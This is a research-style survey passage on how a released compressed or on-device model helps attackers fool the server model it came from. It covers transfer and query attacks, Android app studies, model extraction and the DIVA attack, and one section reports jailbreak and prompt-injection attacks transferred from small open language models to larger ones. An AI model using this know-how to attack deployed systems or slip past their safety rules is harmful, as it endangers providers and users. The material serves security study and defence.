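Hong and colleagues ran P-RGF in batches of ten queries, so q = 10 and D = 3,072 roughly match their CIFAR-10 experiments. The figures below are calculated from Cheng and colleagues' formulas, assuming that the attacker knows α exactly.

| Alignment α | Weight λ* | Effective cosine, surrogate alone | Effective cosine, unguided RGF | Effective cosine, P-RGF |
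|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.100 |

The lower limit is √(1/3090), or about 0.018, which is also the typical cosine of a single random direction. The upper limit is √(19/3090), or about 0.078. P-RGF therefore mixes the two sources of information only over a narrow range, where it improves little on the better of them. Above 0.078, it uses only the surrogate.

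Even a surrogate with an alignment of only 0.1 can save queries, and the saving grows with picture size. To match it, unguided RGF needs about 31 queries per step on a smaller picture and about 1,520 on one of 224 × 224 pixels.

With a well-aligned surrogate, P-RGF becomes a transfer attack in which the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, as in ordinary PGD, and uses queries only to check the alignment and to see whether the target has been fooled. If the alignment drops, the attacker goes back to random directions. When Hong and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 server model as its own surrogate, the attack took 13.7 queries on average, most of them probably in the first batch of ten.

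In principle, an attacker could get a more accurate estimate by combining the surrogate's direction, v, with query results than by relying on v alone. At an alignment of 0.1, using ten queries to measure slopes along directions perpendicular to v, and adding those directions to v in proportion to their slopes, would raise the effective cosine to about 0.115. P-RGF can't combine them this way because it sets a single weight for all its sampled directions. But a 15% better estimate is a small gain for ten extra queries per step.

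### What the prior saved in practice

Cheng and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate to attack three ImageNet models, with q = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. They capped the Euclidean length of the change at √(0.001·D), which is about 8/255 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks.

| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
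|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no surrogate | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, weight fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, weight fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF, calculated weight | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| RGF with coarse noise, no surrogate | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF with coarse noise | 649 | 250 | 232 |

With the calculated weight, the surrogate cut queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, whose architecture was closest to the surrogate's. Success rates hardly changed, since RGF already succeeded on at least 97.7% of pictures. Much of the reduction in queries depended on choosing the weight well. Fixing it at 0.5 cut queries by only 5–15% and slightly lowered success rates.

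In the last two rows, the attacker draws random noise on a 50 × 50 grid and enlarges it to fit the picture. This requires no surrogate and reduces the number of values to search from about 270,000 to 7,500. It makes RGF much more efficient, and the surrogate's additional saving falls to 29%, 33% and 46%. Any estimate of a surrogate's benefit therefore depends on how good the attack is without one.

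The surrogate also became less useful as each attack went on. In the tests on Inception-v3, the average alignment between the two gradients fell from step to step, and the calculated weight fell with it. A surrogate derived from the target may stay aligned for longer, in which case a released model would save more queries than these results suggest.

### Trying a transfer attack first

Attackers can also combine transfer and query attacks without mixing gradients. Suya and colleagues tested an attack that first crafts every picture on surrogates, then runs Square Attack only on those that fail to transfer. They compared it with ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates' gradients to choose which directions to query. All the attackers had the same four surrogates, though plain Square Attack doesn't use them.

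| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Few pictures probably needed close to the average of 117 queries. If the pictures that failed to transfer took the usual 2,317 queries each, they were only about 5% of all the pictures, and the rest needed almost no queries. When the attack uses a model released on a phone, a few pictures that fail to transfer could likewise account for most of the queries.

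Some attacks instead use the server's answers to improve the surrogates, by fine-tuning them or adjusting the weight of each surrogate in a group. The attacker can then reuse what they learn on later pictures, whereas P-RGF starts afresh with each picture.

### Surrogates for label-only attacks

P-RGF and the transfer-first combination both use scores, which the photo host doesn't provide. Researchers had combined surrogates with label-only queries by 2019, when the Biased Boundary Attack used a surrogate's gradient to guide Boundary Attack's random changes. That attack and several successors set the surrogate's influence by trial and error. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives that influence from measurements of the target, much as P-RGF does when scores are available.

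Their attacks search for the direction in which the target's decision boundary is closest to the original picture. Let g(θ) be the distance the attacker must move the picture in direction θ before the target's label changes. Measuring g(θ) takes several queries. An existing method, Sign-OPT, saves queries by testing only whether a small change of direction makes this distance longer or shorter. The attacker moves the original picture by the old distance in the new direction and queries the target once. If the label differs from the original picture's label, the distance is shorter in the new direction.

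A surrogate has its own boundary, and the attacker can compute, without querying the target, how to turn θ to bring that boundary closer. Ma, Xu and colleagues use this direction as the prior in two ways. Prior-Sign-OPT tests it alongside the random directions and gives it a weight of +1 or −1, like the others. Prior-OPT measures how much the distance changes along the prior, which takes a longer search, and weights the prior by that change. It also combines the random directions into a single vector and measures that in the same way.

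Equal voting is a serious flaw when the attacker's surrogate is very good. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, 200 directions and one surrogate, Ma, Xu and colleagues calculate that Prior-Sign-OPT beats Sign-OPT only if the prior's alignment is between about 0.014 and 0.611. With a perfect surrogate, their formulas give Prior-Sign-OPT an expected cosine of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT without a surrogate, because the 199 uninformative votes outweigh the correct one. Prior-OPT doesn't have this problem, so it suits an attacker whose released model is a near-copy of the server model.

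They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the change after a given number of queries. For pictures of this size, they counted an attack as successful if the length of the change was below about 12.3.

| Target | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None (Sign-OPT) | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
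| ResNet-101 | One (Prior-OPT) | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Five (Prior-OPT) | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| ViT | None (Sign-OPT) | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 (Prior-OPT) | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 and ConViT (Prior-OPT) | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Against the ResNet-101, one surrogate brought the average change below the threshold within 2,000 queries, while Sign-OPT's was still far above it. Against the ViT, a ResNet-50 surrogate helped a little at first, but from 5,000 queries on it did slightly worse than no surrogate. Adding ConViT, which is closer in design to the target, restored the advantage. So a surrogate can help a label-only attacker a great deal, but only if it resembles the target.

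In untargeted tests by Ma, Xu and colleagues, an earlier attack called SQBA did better than Prior-OPT when queries were scarce, although they conclude that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms every rival in such attacks. After 1,000 queries against the ViT, SQBA with ConViT as its only surrogate had an average change of 12.9, less than half that of Prior-OPT with two surrogates. Prior-OPT had overtaken it by 5,000 queries. Prior-OPT does better early on if the attacker starts from a picture crafted by PGD on the surrogate. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, starting this way reduced the average change on the ViT after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1. If a photo host closes accounts after a few dozen refusals, the quality of the first picture may matter more than how efficiently the attacker can improve it.

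## How much does the released model help an attacker fool the server?

How much a released model helps an attacker depends mainly on how the provider made it. Hong and colleagues measured this in December 2022 by attacking undefended server models, using 19 pairs of server and released models. They used the same 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures for every attack and ran each experiment five times, except those on the once-for-all network, for which they had only one pretrained model. No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from this one paper.

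### How the attacks are scored

For transfer attacks, Hong and colleagues introduced the relative fooling rate (RFR). Let S be the ordinary test pictures, Sᵒ the versions crafted on the released model and Sˢ the versions crafted on the server model itself. If A(fₛ, ·) is the server model's accuracy on a set of pictures, then

RFR = [A(fₛ, S) − A(fₛ, Sᵒ)] / [A(fₛ, S) − A(fₛ, Sˢ)].

The RFR is the accuracy the server model loses to transferred pictures divided by the accuracy it loses to a white-box attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, the server model was 92% accurate. PGD pictures crafted on the server model cut its accuracy by 92 points, and those crafted on a distilled ResNet18 cut it by 70, so the RFR was 70/92, or 0.76. FGSM pictures cut it by 61 points when crafted on the server model and by 12 when crafted on the ResNet18, for an RFR of 0.20.

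An RFR of 1.00 therefore means that the released model was as useful to the attacker as the server model would have been, not that every picture fooled the server. For FGSM in this test, it would mean a 61-point drop in the server model's accuracy, to about a third.

Hong and colleagues preferred RFR to an existing measure of transferability because that measure could be misleading. It gave the distilled ResNet18 a lower score under PGD (0.18) than under FGSM (0.26), although PGD did nearly six times as much damage to the server model.

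For query attacks, the score is the fooling rate (FR):

FR = (pictures that fool the server model within 4,000 queries) / (pictures the attacker tried).

The researchers also report the average number of queries. All the query results come from P-RGF, the attack that uses a surrogate's gradient as a prior.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The server model was a ResNet50 with 91.0% accuracy. The first three rows of the table are baselines, and the rest are released models.

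| Attacker's surrogate | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| Newly trained ResNet50 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| The server model itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.7 | 100% |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.9 | 100% |
| Pruned | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15.1 | 100% |
| ResNet18, distilled | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| NASNet, distilled | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1,713 | 62% |
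| NASNet, from scratch | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1,486 | 67% |
| MobileNetV2, from scratch | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet, from scratch | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |

For an attacker, having the quantised or pruned model was almost as good as having the server model. The attacks averaged about 14 queries, so most must have succeeded almost at once.

The quantised model raises the fooling rate by 72 percentage points over that of an attacker with no surrogate, and by 18 points over that of an attacker who can train their own ResNet50. For MobileNetV2, the increases are 59 and 5 points. The photo host's attacker probably has no large collection of labelled explicit pictures to train on, so releasing even a MobileNetV2 trained from scratch could help them considerably.

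The query averages appear to count every failed attempt as 4,000 queries. Without a surrogate, 72% of attempts failed, which would account for 2,880 of the 3,047-query average. The successful attempts would then have taken an average of about 600 queries, some 40 times as many as with the quantised model, whereas the reported averages differ by a factor of about 220. An attacker without a surrogate might also succeed in well over 28% of attempts by using random search.

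The results for newly trained models are noisier. Attacks using the newly trained ResNet50 took 864 queries on average, with a spread of 314 between runs, so we can't confidently distinguish it from the distilled ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. NASNet and SqueezeNet look worse for the attacker than the newly trained ResNet50, at least on fooling rate.

Hong and colleagues suggest that distillation often increases vulnerability because it makes the student's outputs resemble the teacher's. Their table gives little support for this. It includes no ResNet18 trained without distillation for comparison, and the distilled NASNet was slightly less useful to the attacker than the one trained without distillation.

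PGD also transferred better than FGSM from separately trained surrogates, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found in their ImageNet benchmark. Pictures crafted on a fresh ResNet50 lowered the server model's accuracy by 79 points with PGD and only 16 with FGSM. The larger steps may be part of the reason, since they let PGD use the whole budget even if a step or two reverses direction. CIFAR-10's tiny pictures and the shared training data may also matter.

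### Results on ImageNet

| Attacker's surrogate | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2,559 | 38% |
| Newly trained ResNet50 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 650 | 87% |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.2 | 100% |
| Pruned | 0.44 | 0.77 | 601 | 88% |
| NASNet, from scratch | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1,952 | 54% |
| MobileNetV2, from scratch | 0.16 | 0.35 | 1,841 | 57% |
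| SqueezeNet, from scratch | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1,914 | 55% |

Releasing a quantised model was again as bad for the provider as giving the server model away. The compact architectures helped an attacker with no surrogate by 16 to 19 percentage points, but were much less useful than a ResNet50 the attacker trained themselves. An attacker who had suitable data and guessed the server's architecture would therefore do better to train their own model than to use a compact release. SqueezeNet helped the attacker roughly as much as the other two compact models, although its accuracy was only 50.2%, about 20 points below theirs.

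Oddly, the pruned model did no better than a fresh ResNet50, and its runs varied widely, with a spread of 364 queries around an average of 601. When Hong and colleagues later tested a defence on pruned ImageNet models, the undefended model they started from had RFRs of 0.97 and 1.00, and P-RGF succeeded every time, in 12.2 queries on average. The 12.2 average agrees with the CIFAR-10 results and with what one would expect of a network that keeps half the server model's connections, so it seems safer for a provider to rely on it than on the more reassuring 601.

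### Gradient alignment explains most of the pattern

Demontis and colleagues' derivation implies that gradient alignment predicts transfer. Hong and colleagues tested this by averaging each CIFAR-10 model's gradient alignment with the server model over 1,000 pictures. The quantised and pruned models aligned most closely with the server model. Models that the provider had to train aligned less closely, and changing the architecture reduced alignment more than retraining the same architecture did.

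Transfer worked best between the most similar pair of models and worst between the least similar. Once alignment fell below about 0.3 to 0.4, the RFR was 0.1–0.25 for FGSM and 0.3–0.8 for PGD, and P-RGF's fooling rate was 55–90%. FGSM's results are closer to the alignment itself, as the theory would suggest for a single-step attack. PGD transfers better from the same surrogate because it can keep taking steps until the input also crosses the server model's boundary.

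Alignment also helps explain why the released models trained from scratch rank in the same order under PGD and P-RGF. An alignment of 0.2 or 0.3 is well above the level at which P-RGF relies on the surrogate alone, so both attacks mostly follow the surrogate's gradients.

Two other similarity measures predicted vulnerability less well. One compared the models' outputs before they become probabilities, and the other compared their activations, the internal values just before the final classification layer. A cosine between activations requires the same number of values from both models, but MobileNetV2 has 1,024 and the ResNets have 256. Even two networks with the same architecture may learn the same features in a different order, which would make the cosine near zero although the features match. Input gradients avoid both problems because every model receives the same pixels.

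The evidence for gradient alignment comes from only a handful of models, though. They are either near-copies of the server model or separately trained, with little in between, and the near-copies share much more with the server model than their gradients. Two further tests come closer to varying one factor at a time.

### Longer training and a different architecture

In the first test, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the trained CIFAR-10 ResNet50 for another 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They saved a copy every ten epochs and used each one to attack the original. Accuracy didn't fall. FGSM's RFR dropped from 0.82 to 0.54, but PGD's stayed at about 1.0. The average number of queries P-RGF needed rose from 20 to 70, but its fooling rate didn't change.

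So 200 epochs of extra training, as many as the original training took, left the server model just as exposed to the stronger transfer attack. A ResNet50 trained for the same number of epochs from new random weights had a PGD RFR of 0.66. The starting weights apparently matter far more than the amount of training. If a provider only continues training the server model before releasing it, the released model will probably look safer under FGSM without being much safer.

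The second test used the once-for-all sub-networks, which share their parameters with the server model. Hong and colleagues measured the architectural difference between each sub-network and the server model by adding up their differences in layers per unit, expansion ratio and kernel size. For example, a (2, 3, 7) sub-network differs from the (4, 6, 7) server model by 2 + 3 + 0 = 5.

| Sub-network | Difference | Accuracy | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries |
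|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6, 7) | 2 | 75.0% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 27.9 |
| (4, 6, 3) | 4 | 77.0% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 21.5 |
| (2, 3, 7) | 5 | 71.8% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 38.1 |
| (2, 6, 3) | 6 | 74.0% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 42.3 |
| (4, 3, 3) | 7 | 75.0% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 40.2 |
| (2, 3, 3) | 9 | 70.6% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 122.3 |

FGSM's RFR falls steadily as the difference grows, even though the measure of difference is crude and counts one layer the same as one unit of kernel size. PGD's RFR barely changes until the last row. P-RGF still fooled the server model on at least 98% of pictures with every sub-network. It succeeded 34% of the time with no surrogate, using 2,726 queries, and 67% of the time with an unrelated MobileNetV2, using 1,388 queries.

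Accuracy falls from 78.2% for the server model to 70.6% for the smallest of these sub-networks, although the paper describes it as almost unchanged across them. A provider that released the smallest one would lose nearly eight points of accuracy, and PGD would still have 95% of its white-box effect.

FGSM's success rate probably falls first because it takes a single step, using only the gradient at the original picture. If some of the gradient's signs are wrong, no later step can correct them. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step on a surrogate that still shares much of the server model's loss surface. Its perturbations are also usually stronger than necessary, so a slightly worse match between the two models' gradients makes it fail on only a few more pictures. A provider who tests only with FGSM could easily mistake an unsafe release for a safe one.

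### Other tests of compressed models

The idea that attacks transfer between a model and its compressed version predates the 2022 experiment. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* cites earlier work in which the success of transfer depended heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack, while stronger compression made transfer only slightly harder.

Pruning can matter more if it happens during training. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many pictures. It found that soft filter pruning, which removes whole filters during training, produced networks with rather different features and could protect them against perturbations from other compressed and uncompressed models. Hong and colleagues pruned a finished network, so its features had no chance to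 diverge.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) contradicts some earlier reports that attacks transfer poorly to quantised models. The researchers used 50,000 queries to train surrogates to imitate 8-bit models running on small devices, then crafted attack images on the surrogates. The images transferred about equally well to the 8-bit hardware and to full-precision models. This fits the view that rounding changes little of what an attacker needs, but in a separate comparison in the same paper the attack weakened on full-precision models, so the results aren't entirely consistent.

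### Two cloud services

Hong and colleagues also tried their attack on two commercial services that build both a server model and an edge model (one meant for devices) from a customer's data.

With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the edge model was functionally identical to the server model, differing only in its quantisation and the software libraries used for the device. Transfer and query attacks both succeeded about 100% of the time, and the query attacks needed fewer than 20 queries. This matched the laboratory result for quantisation.

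The edge model did not help P-RGF fool the server model when Google's AutoML built both. The researchers had AutoML build two CIFAR-10 models, a server model with 92% accuracy and an edge model with 93%. P-RGF with no surrogate fooled the server model 23% of the time, using 3,180 queries on average. With the edge model as the prior, it succeeded 20% of the time and averaged 3,254 queries. The transfer score for FGSM was 0.14, compared with 0.03–0.05 for the researchers' own models, but the score for PGD was only 0.10, no higher than for most of those models.

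Three things made the attack harder. First, AutoML supplied the edge model as a TFLite file, which can classify pictures but doesn't compute gradients. The researchers assumed that an attacker could recover the parameters and build a stand-in with approximate gradients, and they acknowledge that this attack is much weaker than a true white-box attack. Second, the server showed only the predicted class, whereas P-RGF is designed for scores. Third, the server accepted only pictures with whole-number pixel values, so rounding could erase small changes.

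Rounding seems unlikely to fully explain the poor PGD results, though Hong and colleagues name it as the main reason. A step of 2/255 is exactly two levels on the scale from 0 to 255, so a picture built from such steps should lose little when rounded. Rounding ought to hurt P-RGF more, since its trial movements can be smaller than one level. Poor gradients can't explain everything either, because the researchers' own surrogates, whose gradients they could compute exactly, also did badly, with PGD scores between 0.07 and 0.13. AutoML's server model may have had less in common with any of the surrogates, including Google's own edge model.

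The laboratory figures are for an attacker who can compute exact gradients on the released model and see the server's scores. They were close to the results for SageMaker, where the released model was a near-copy of the server's, but much too high for AutoML. A provider would need to know which of these cases its release resembles before applying the figures to it. The AutoML result may also be out of date. TIM, a tool covered in the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), automatically rebuilds prediction-only models in a form that researchers can test for adversarial weaknesses. This suggests that a file format without gradients is less of a barrier than it was in 2022.

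### Language models

Providers now publish small versions of many language models, and since 2025 researchers have used some as surrogates for larger ones. They try to make a model break its safety rules (a jailbreak) or follow instructions hidden in material it reads (a prompt injection). Success rates depend on the task and on how the researchers judge the answers, so they aren't comparable with the fooling rates above and are only loosely comparable with each other.

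In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used the public Qwen3-4B as a surrogate for three much larger Qwen3 models. They kept only attacks that had worked on the small model at least sometimes. Two attack variants succeeded in 61% and 48% of trials on the small model and in 22–36% on the larger ones. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller model from the same family therefore helped the attacker a good deal, but far less than a quantised image classifier did.

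*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports the closest case to a provider exposing its own server model. Attacks developed on OpenAI's public gpt-oss-20b succeeded 84% of the time on that model and 71–76% of the time on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. How much the shared provider contributed to this transfer is unclear, because attacks developed on a mixture of models also transferred strongly to closed models from other families.

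Whether two models belong to the same family can determine whether an attack transfers between them. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), an attack made on one defended Llama model succeeded 63.9% of the time on another with a similar defence, while attacks made on Mistral and Qwen models never succeeded. But attacks can also transfer poorly within a family. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which covers four generations of Google's Gemma models, attacks succeeded 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed on, but only 1.4–7.9% of the time on another. Unlike a compressed copy, which is derived from a particular server model, each Gemma generation is a new model.

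Similar internal representations seem to predict transfer here too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. They measured similarity by whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. After they trained surrogates to imitate a target's answers to harmless questions, attacks transferred better. This is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 results that distillation helps attackers, because it compares the same surrogate before and after this training.

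*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between model similarity and attack transfer within model families. But attacks made on Hermes-2, a model in the Mistral family, succeeded 75% of the time on its relative NeuralChat, while attacks made on NeuralChat succeeded only 13% of the time on Hermes-2. A symmetric measure of similarity can't predict that difference, so a provider who wants to know what a release exposes has to test attacks made on the released model against the server model.

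### Models that combine pictures and text

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numerical features, and a language model that takes those features as input. An attacker may need only the encoder. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures using only a public encoder, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and badly degraded the captions and answers of complete models built on it. A provider that reuses its server model's encoder in a phone app might therefore expose the server model, even if the rest of the app's model is new.

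*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenVLA, a robot-control model. Attacks built on the public vision-language model that its developers started from worked substantially better than attacks built on a surrogate with the same language model but a different vision encoder. For web-browsing agents, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports success rates of only 4.5–23.8% for attacks transferred between models with different architectures.

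But attackers don't always need a model related to the target. Many vision-language models learn visual features similar to those of CLIP, a public family of models trained to match pictures with captions. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), pictures crafted on several CLIP models fooled closed commercial systems. The best method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) achieved targeted success rates of about 61–93% on closed models. Where attacks crafted on public models already transfer this well, a provider's own small model gives an attacker less extra help.

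Transfer can also give a query attack a better starting point. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) attacked Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with a limit of 1,000 queries and a large perturbation budget of 32/255. Queries alone succeeded 26.3% of the time, and transfer from three CLIP models succeeded 57.9% of the time. Starting the queries from the transferred picture raised the success rate to 71.9%. The combination brought no improvement on a smaller Qwen model, which couldn't reliably tell the candidate pictures apart and so gave the attacker no useful feedback.

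Some compression methods create weaknesses that the full model doesn't have. To save computation, a vision-language model can rank the pieces of a picture by importance and discard the lowest-ranked ones. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to disrupt this ranking, so that the model discarded pieces it needed. The failures disappeared when they switched compression off. A picture that fools a phone's model in this way would therefore not fool a server that keeps every piece.

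## What if the released model is itself the target?

An attacker who wants to fool the filter on other people's phones can test attacks on their own copy of the app, where the provider's query limits and account bans don't apply. If they recover the parameters, they can run PGD with exact gradients on the model they want to fool. The server model's robustness then helps only if the compressed model on the phone retains some of it.

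Getting the picture to the victim's model is the harder part. In their 2026 survey of mobile AI, Huang and colleagues call control over a victim's inputs a strong and less practical assumption, because people normally choose what their own phone analyses. A skin-cancer app, for example, examines a photo its user has just taken, which an attacker elsewhere can't easily alter. A filter for incoming pictures is more exposed because it examines files from strangers. Phone owners control all their own inputs, but an owner who only wants to disable their own filter could modify the app instead.

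### Three studies of Android apps

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 measured how easily outsiders could fool models in real apps. All three concern TFLite, Google's format for models on phones, and cover apps available at the time.

Many app developers fine-tune a public pretrained model for their own task. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, used this to find surrogates. They collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. Of these, 182 came unchanged from a Google vision framework. They compared each of the other 85 with public models on TensorFlow Hub by finding the longest sequence of layers that the two networks shared. If two networks of 60 layers share a sequence of 54, their structural similarity is 2 × 54/120, or 0.9. By this measure, 43 of the 85 were more than 80% similar to a public model, although the paper's introduction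 gives a higher share.

They then attacked ten apps, using ten images for each and eleven attack algorithms. Images crafted on the matching public model fooled the apps 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for images crafted on a randomly chosen public model. The rate ranged from 4% to 57% between apps and rose with the app's similarity to the public model (correlation 0.93). The apps may have got some of these images wrong even without an attack. Against the skin-cancer app, for example, ten of the eleven algorithms had the same score, three images out of ten, when they used a randomly chosen public model.

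In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), Cao, Fan and colleagues attacked the same ten apps without reading any parameters. They collected each app's labels for pictures they supplied, trained a VGG-11 network to reproduce those labels, and used the network to craft adversarial examples with MI-FGSM and a budget of 12/255. The attack succeeded on an average of 66.6% of the pictures that the app had classified correctly beforehand, with a range from 35% to 91%. It beat the earlier method on eight of the ten apps.

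The method didn't need many labels. For an app that recognises flowers, a substitute trained on 687 pictures reached 86% accuracy, and adding more pictures improved it little. The method has to find where the app calls its model, so Cao and colleagues consider it suitable only for apps whose code isn't obfuscated.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, collected 63,112 apps and found 1,345 models in 394 of them. Fifty-three apps used models fine-tuned from public ones. To make an app misclassify a chosen class, they trained a surrogate on the same public base to separate that class from one other, then used the surrogate to craft images. In a laboratory test on a flower recogniser, these images succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 14% for images crafted on the public base alone. The rate rose to 44% when the second class was the one the recogniser most often confused with the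 first. The method fooled 38 of the 53 apps. It failed on others because the app contained no list of labels, or because there were too few pictures of a rare subject, such as prostate cancer, to train the surrogate.

| Year | Surrogate | Apps attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Most similar public model | 10 | 23% of images, on average |
| 2021 | Network trained on the app's answers | 10 | 66.6% of images, on average |
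| 2022 | Two-class model on the same public base | 53 | 38 apps fooled (71.7%) |

The last figure counts apps, so it can't be compared with the other two.

None of these attacks used the target's own gradients, which a TFLite file doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues' survey covers two tools, TIM and REOM, that turn these files back into models that support gradients. The success rates from 2021 and 2022 therefore probably understate what a well-equipped attacker can do now.

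### Can the provider keep the parameters secret?

*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 41% of machine-learning apps didn't protect their models and that researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones, which implies that about 80% were extractable overall. These figures date from 2021 or before, so current apps may do better. Encryption protects the stored file, but the app has to decrypt the model to run it, and the survey by Huang and colleagues describes several tools that recover models at that stage.

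The survey also reports results for stronger protections:

| Protection | How it works | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the structure and parameters | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% slower, 20% more memory |
| DynaMO | Transforms weights so that they are correct only in combination | Extracted weights fall from 98.8% to 52.5% | 28% more memory |
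| MMGuard | Ties the model to a key from its own app | A copied model is useless without the key | 449 ms longer start-up; works on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | The exposed part alone is 10% accurate | Needs trusted hardware |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in trusted hardware | Protects parameters and working data from the rest of the phone | First word arrives 5–28% later |

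Attackers can get around some of these protections. DynaMO's developers built it after finding that ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to an attacker who watches the app run. Splitting a model between trusted and ordinary hardware is also vulnerable if the provider started from a public model, because ArrowMatch, an attack in the survey, recovers lightly disguised weights by comparing them with the public ones.

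Even if the model's internals stayed completely secret, an attacker could still query it without limit. Cao and colleagues needed only the app's answers, and label-only attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack can also work from answers alone. The app could limit how often it runs its model, but an attacker who controls the phone may be able to remove or reset that limit.

Researchers have paid much more attention to theft than to this problem. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* covers 71 works from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial attacks, but the review found no papers on defending against them. Huang and colleagues count software obfuscation as a defence against adversarial attacks, but this makes the model harder to inspect without making it more robust to them.

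### Pictures that fool the phone but not the server

A picture crafted on the released model often fools the server model too, which may alert the provider. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called DIVA that avoids this by looking for pictures that the compressed, released model gets wrong and the original model on the server gets right.

Let pₛ be the probability that the original model gives to the correct label, and pᵣ the probability that the compressed model gives to it. DIVA chooses the change δ that maximises

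pₛ(x + δ) − c · pᵣ(x + δ),

with δ inside the usual budget. The weight c sets the balance between keeping the original correct and fooling the compressed model. The main experiments use c = 1 and search with PGD.

If raising one pixel value slightly lowers pₛ by 0.02 and pᵣ by 0.03, the objective rises by 0.01, so DIVA raises the value. At another pixel, the same change lowers pₛ by 0.03 and pᵣ by 0.02. Ordinary PGD would still raise that value, but DIVA lowers it because the original model is more sensitive there. Where the models respond identically, the changes cancel and the attack gains nothing. DIVA therefore relies on differences between the models, unlike transfer attacks, which rely on similarities. In one example, the original model classified an altered image of a pineapple as a pineapple with 76% confidence, while the 8-bit version classified it as a cairn with 79% confidence.

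Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on 8-bit versions of three ImageNet networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121), with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each test used 3,000 pictures that all the relevant models had classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the 8-bit model was wrong and the original was still right.

| Attack | Models the attacker holds | Success rate |
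|---|---|---|
| PGD on the compressed model | Compressed | 30–51% |
| DIVA | Compressed and original | 92–97% |
| DIVA with a rebuilt original | Compressed | 71–96% |
| DIVA with both models rebuilt | Neither | 30–77% |

Staying hidden from the original model made the attack only slightly less effective against the compressed one. DIVA fooled the compressed model on 95–97% of pictures, compared with 98–99% for PGD. In a face-recognition test with 150 people, DIVA succeeded 98% of the time. In one case, only the compressed model misidentified an altered photo of Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld.

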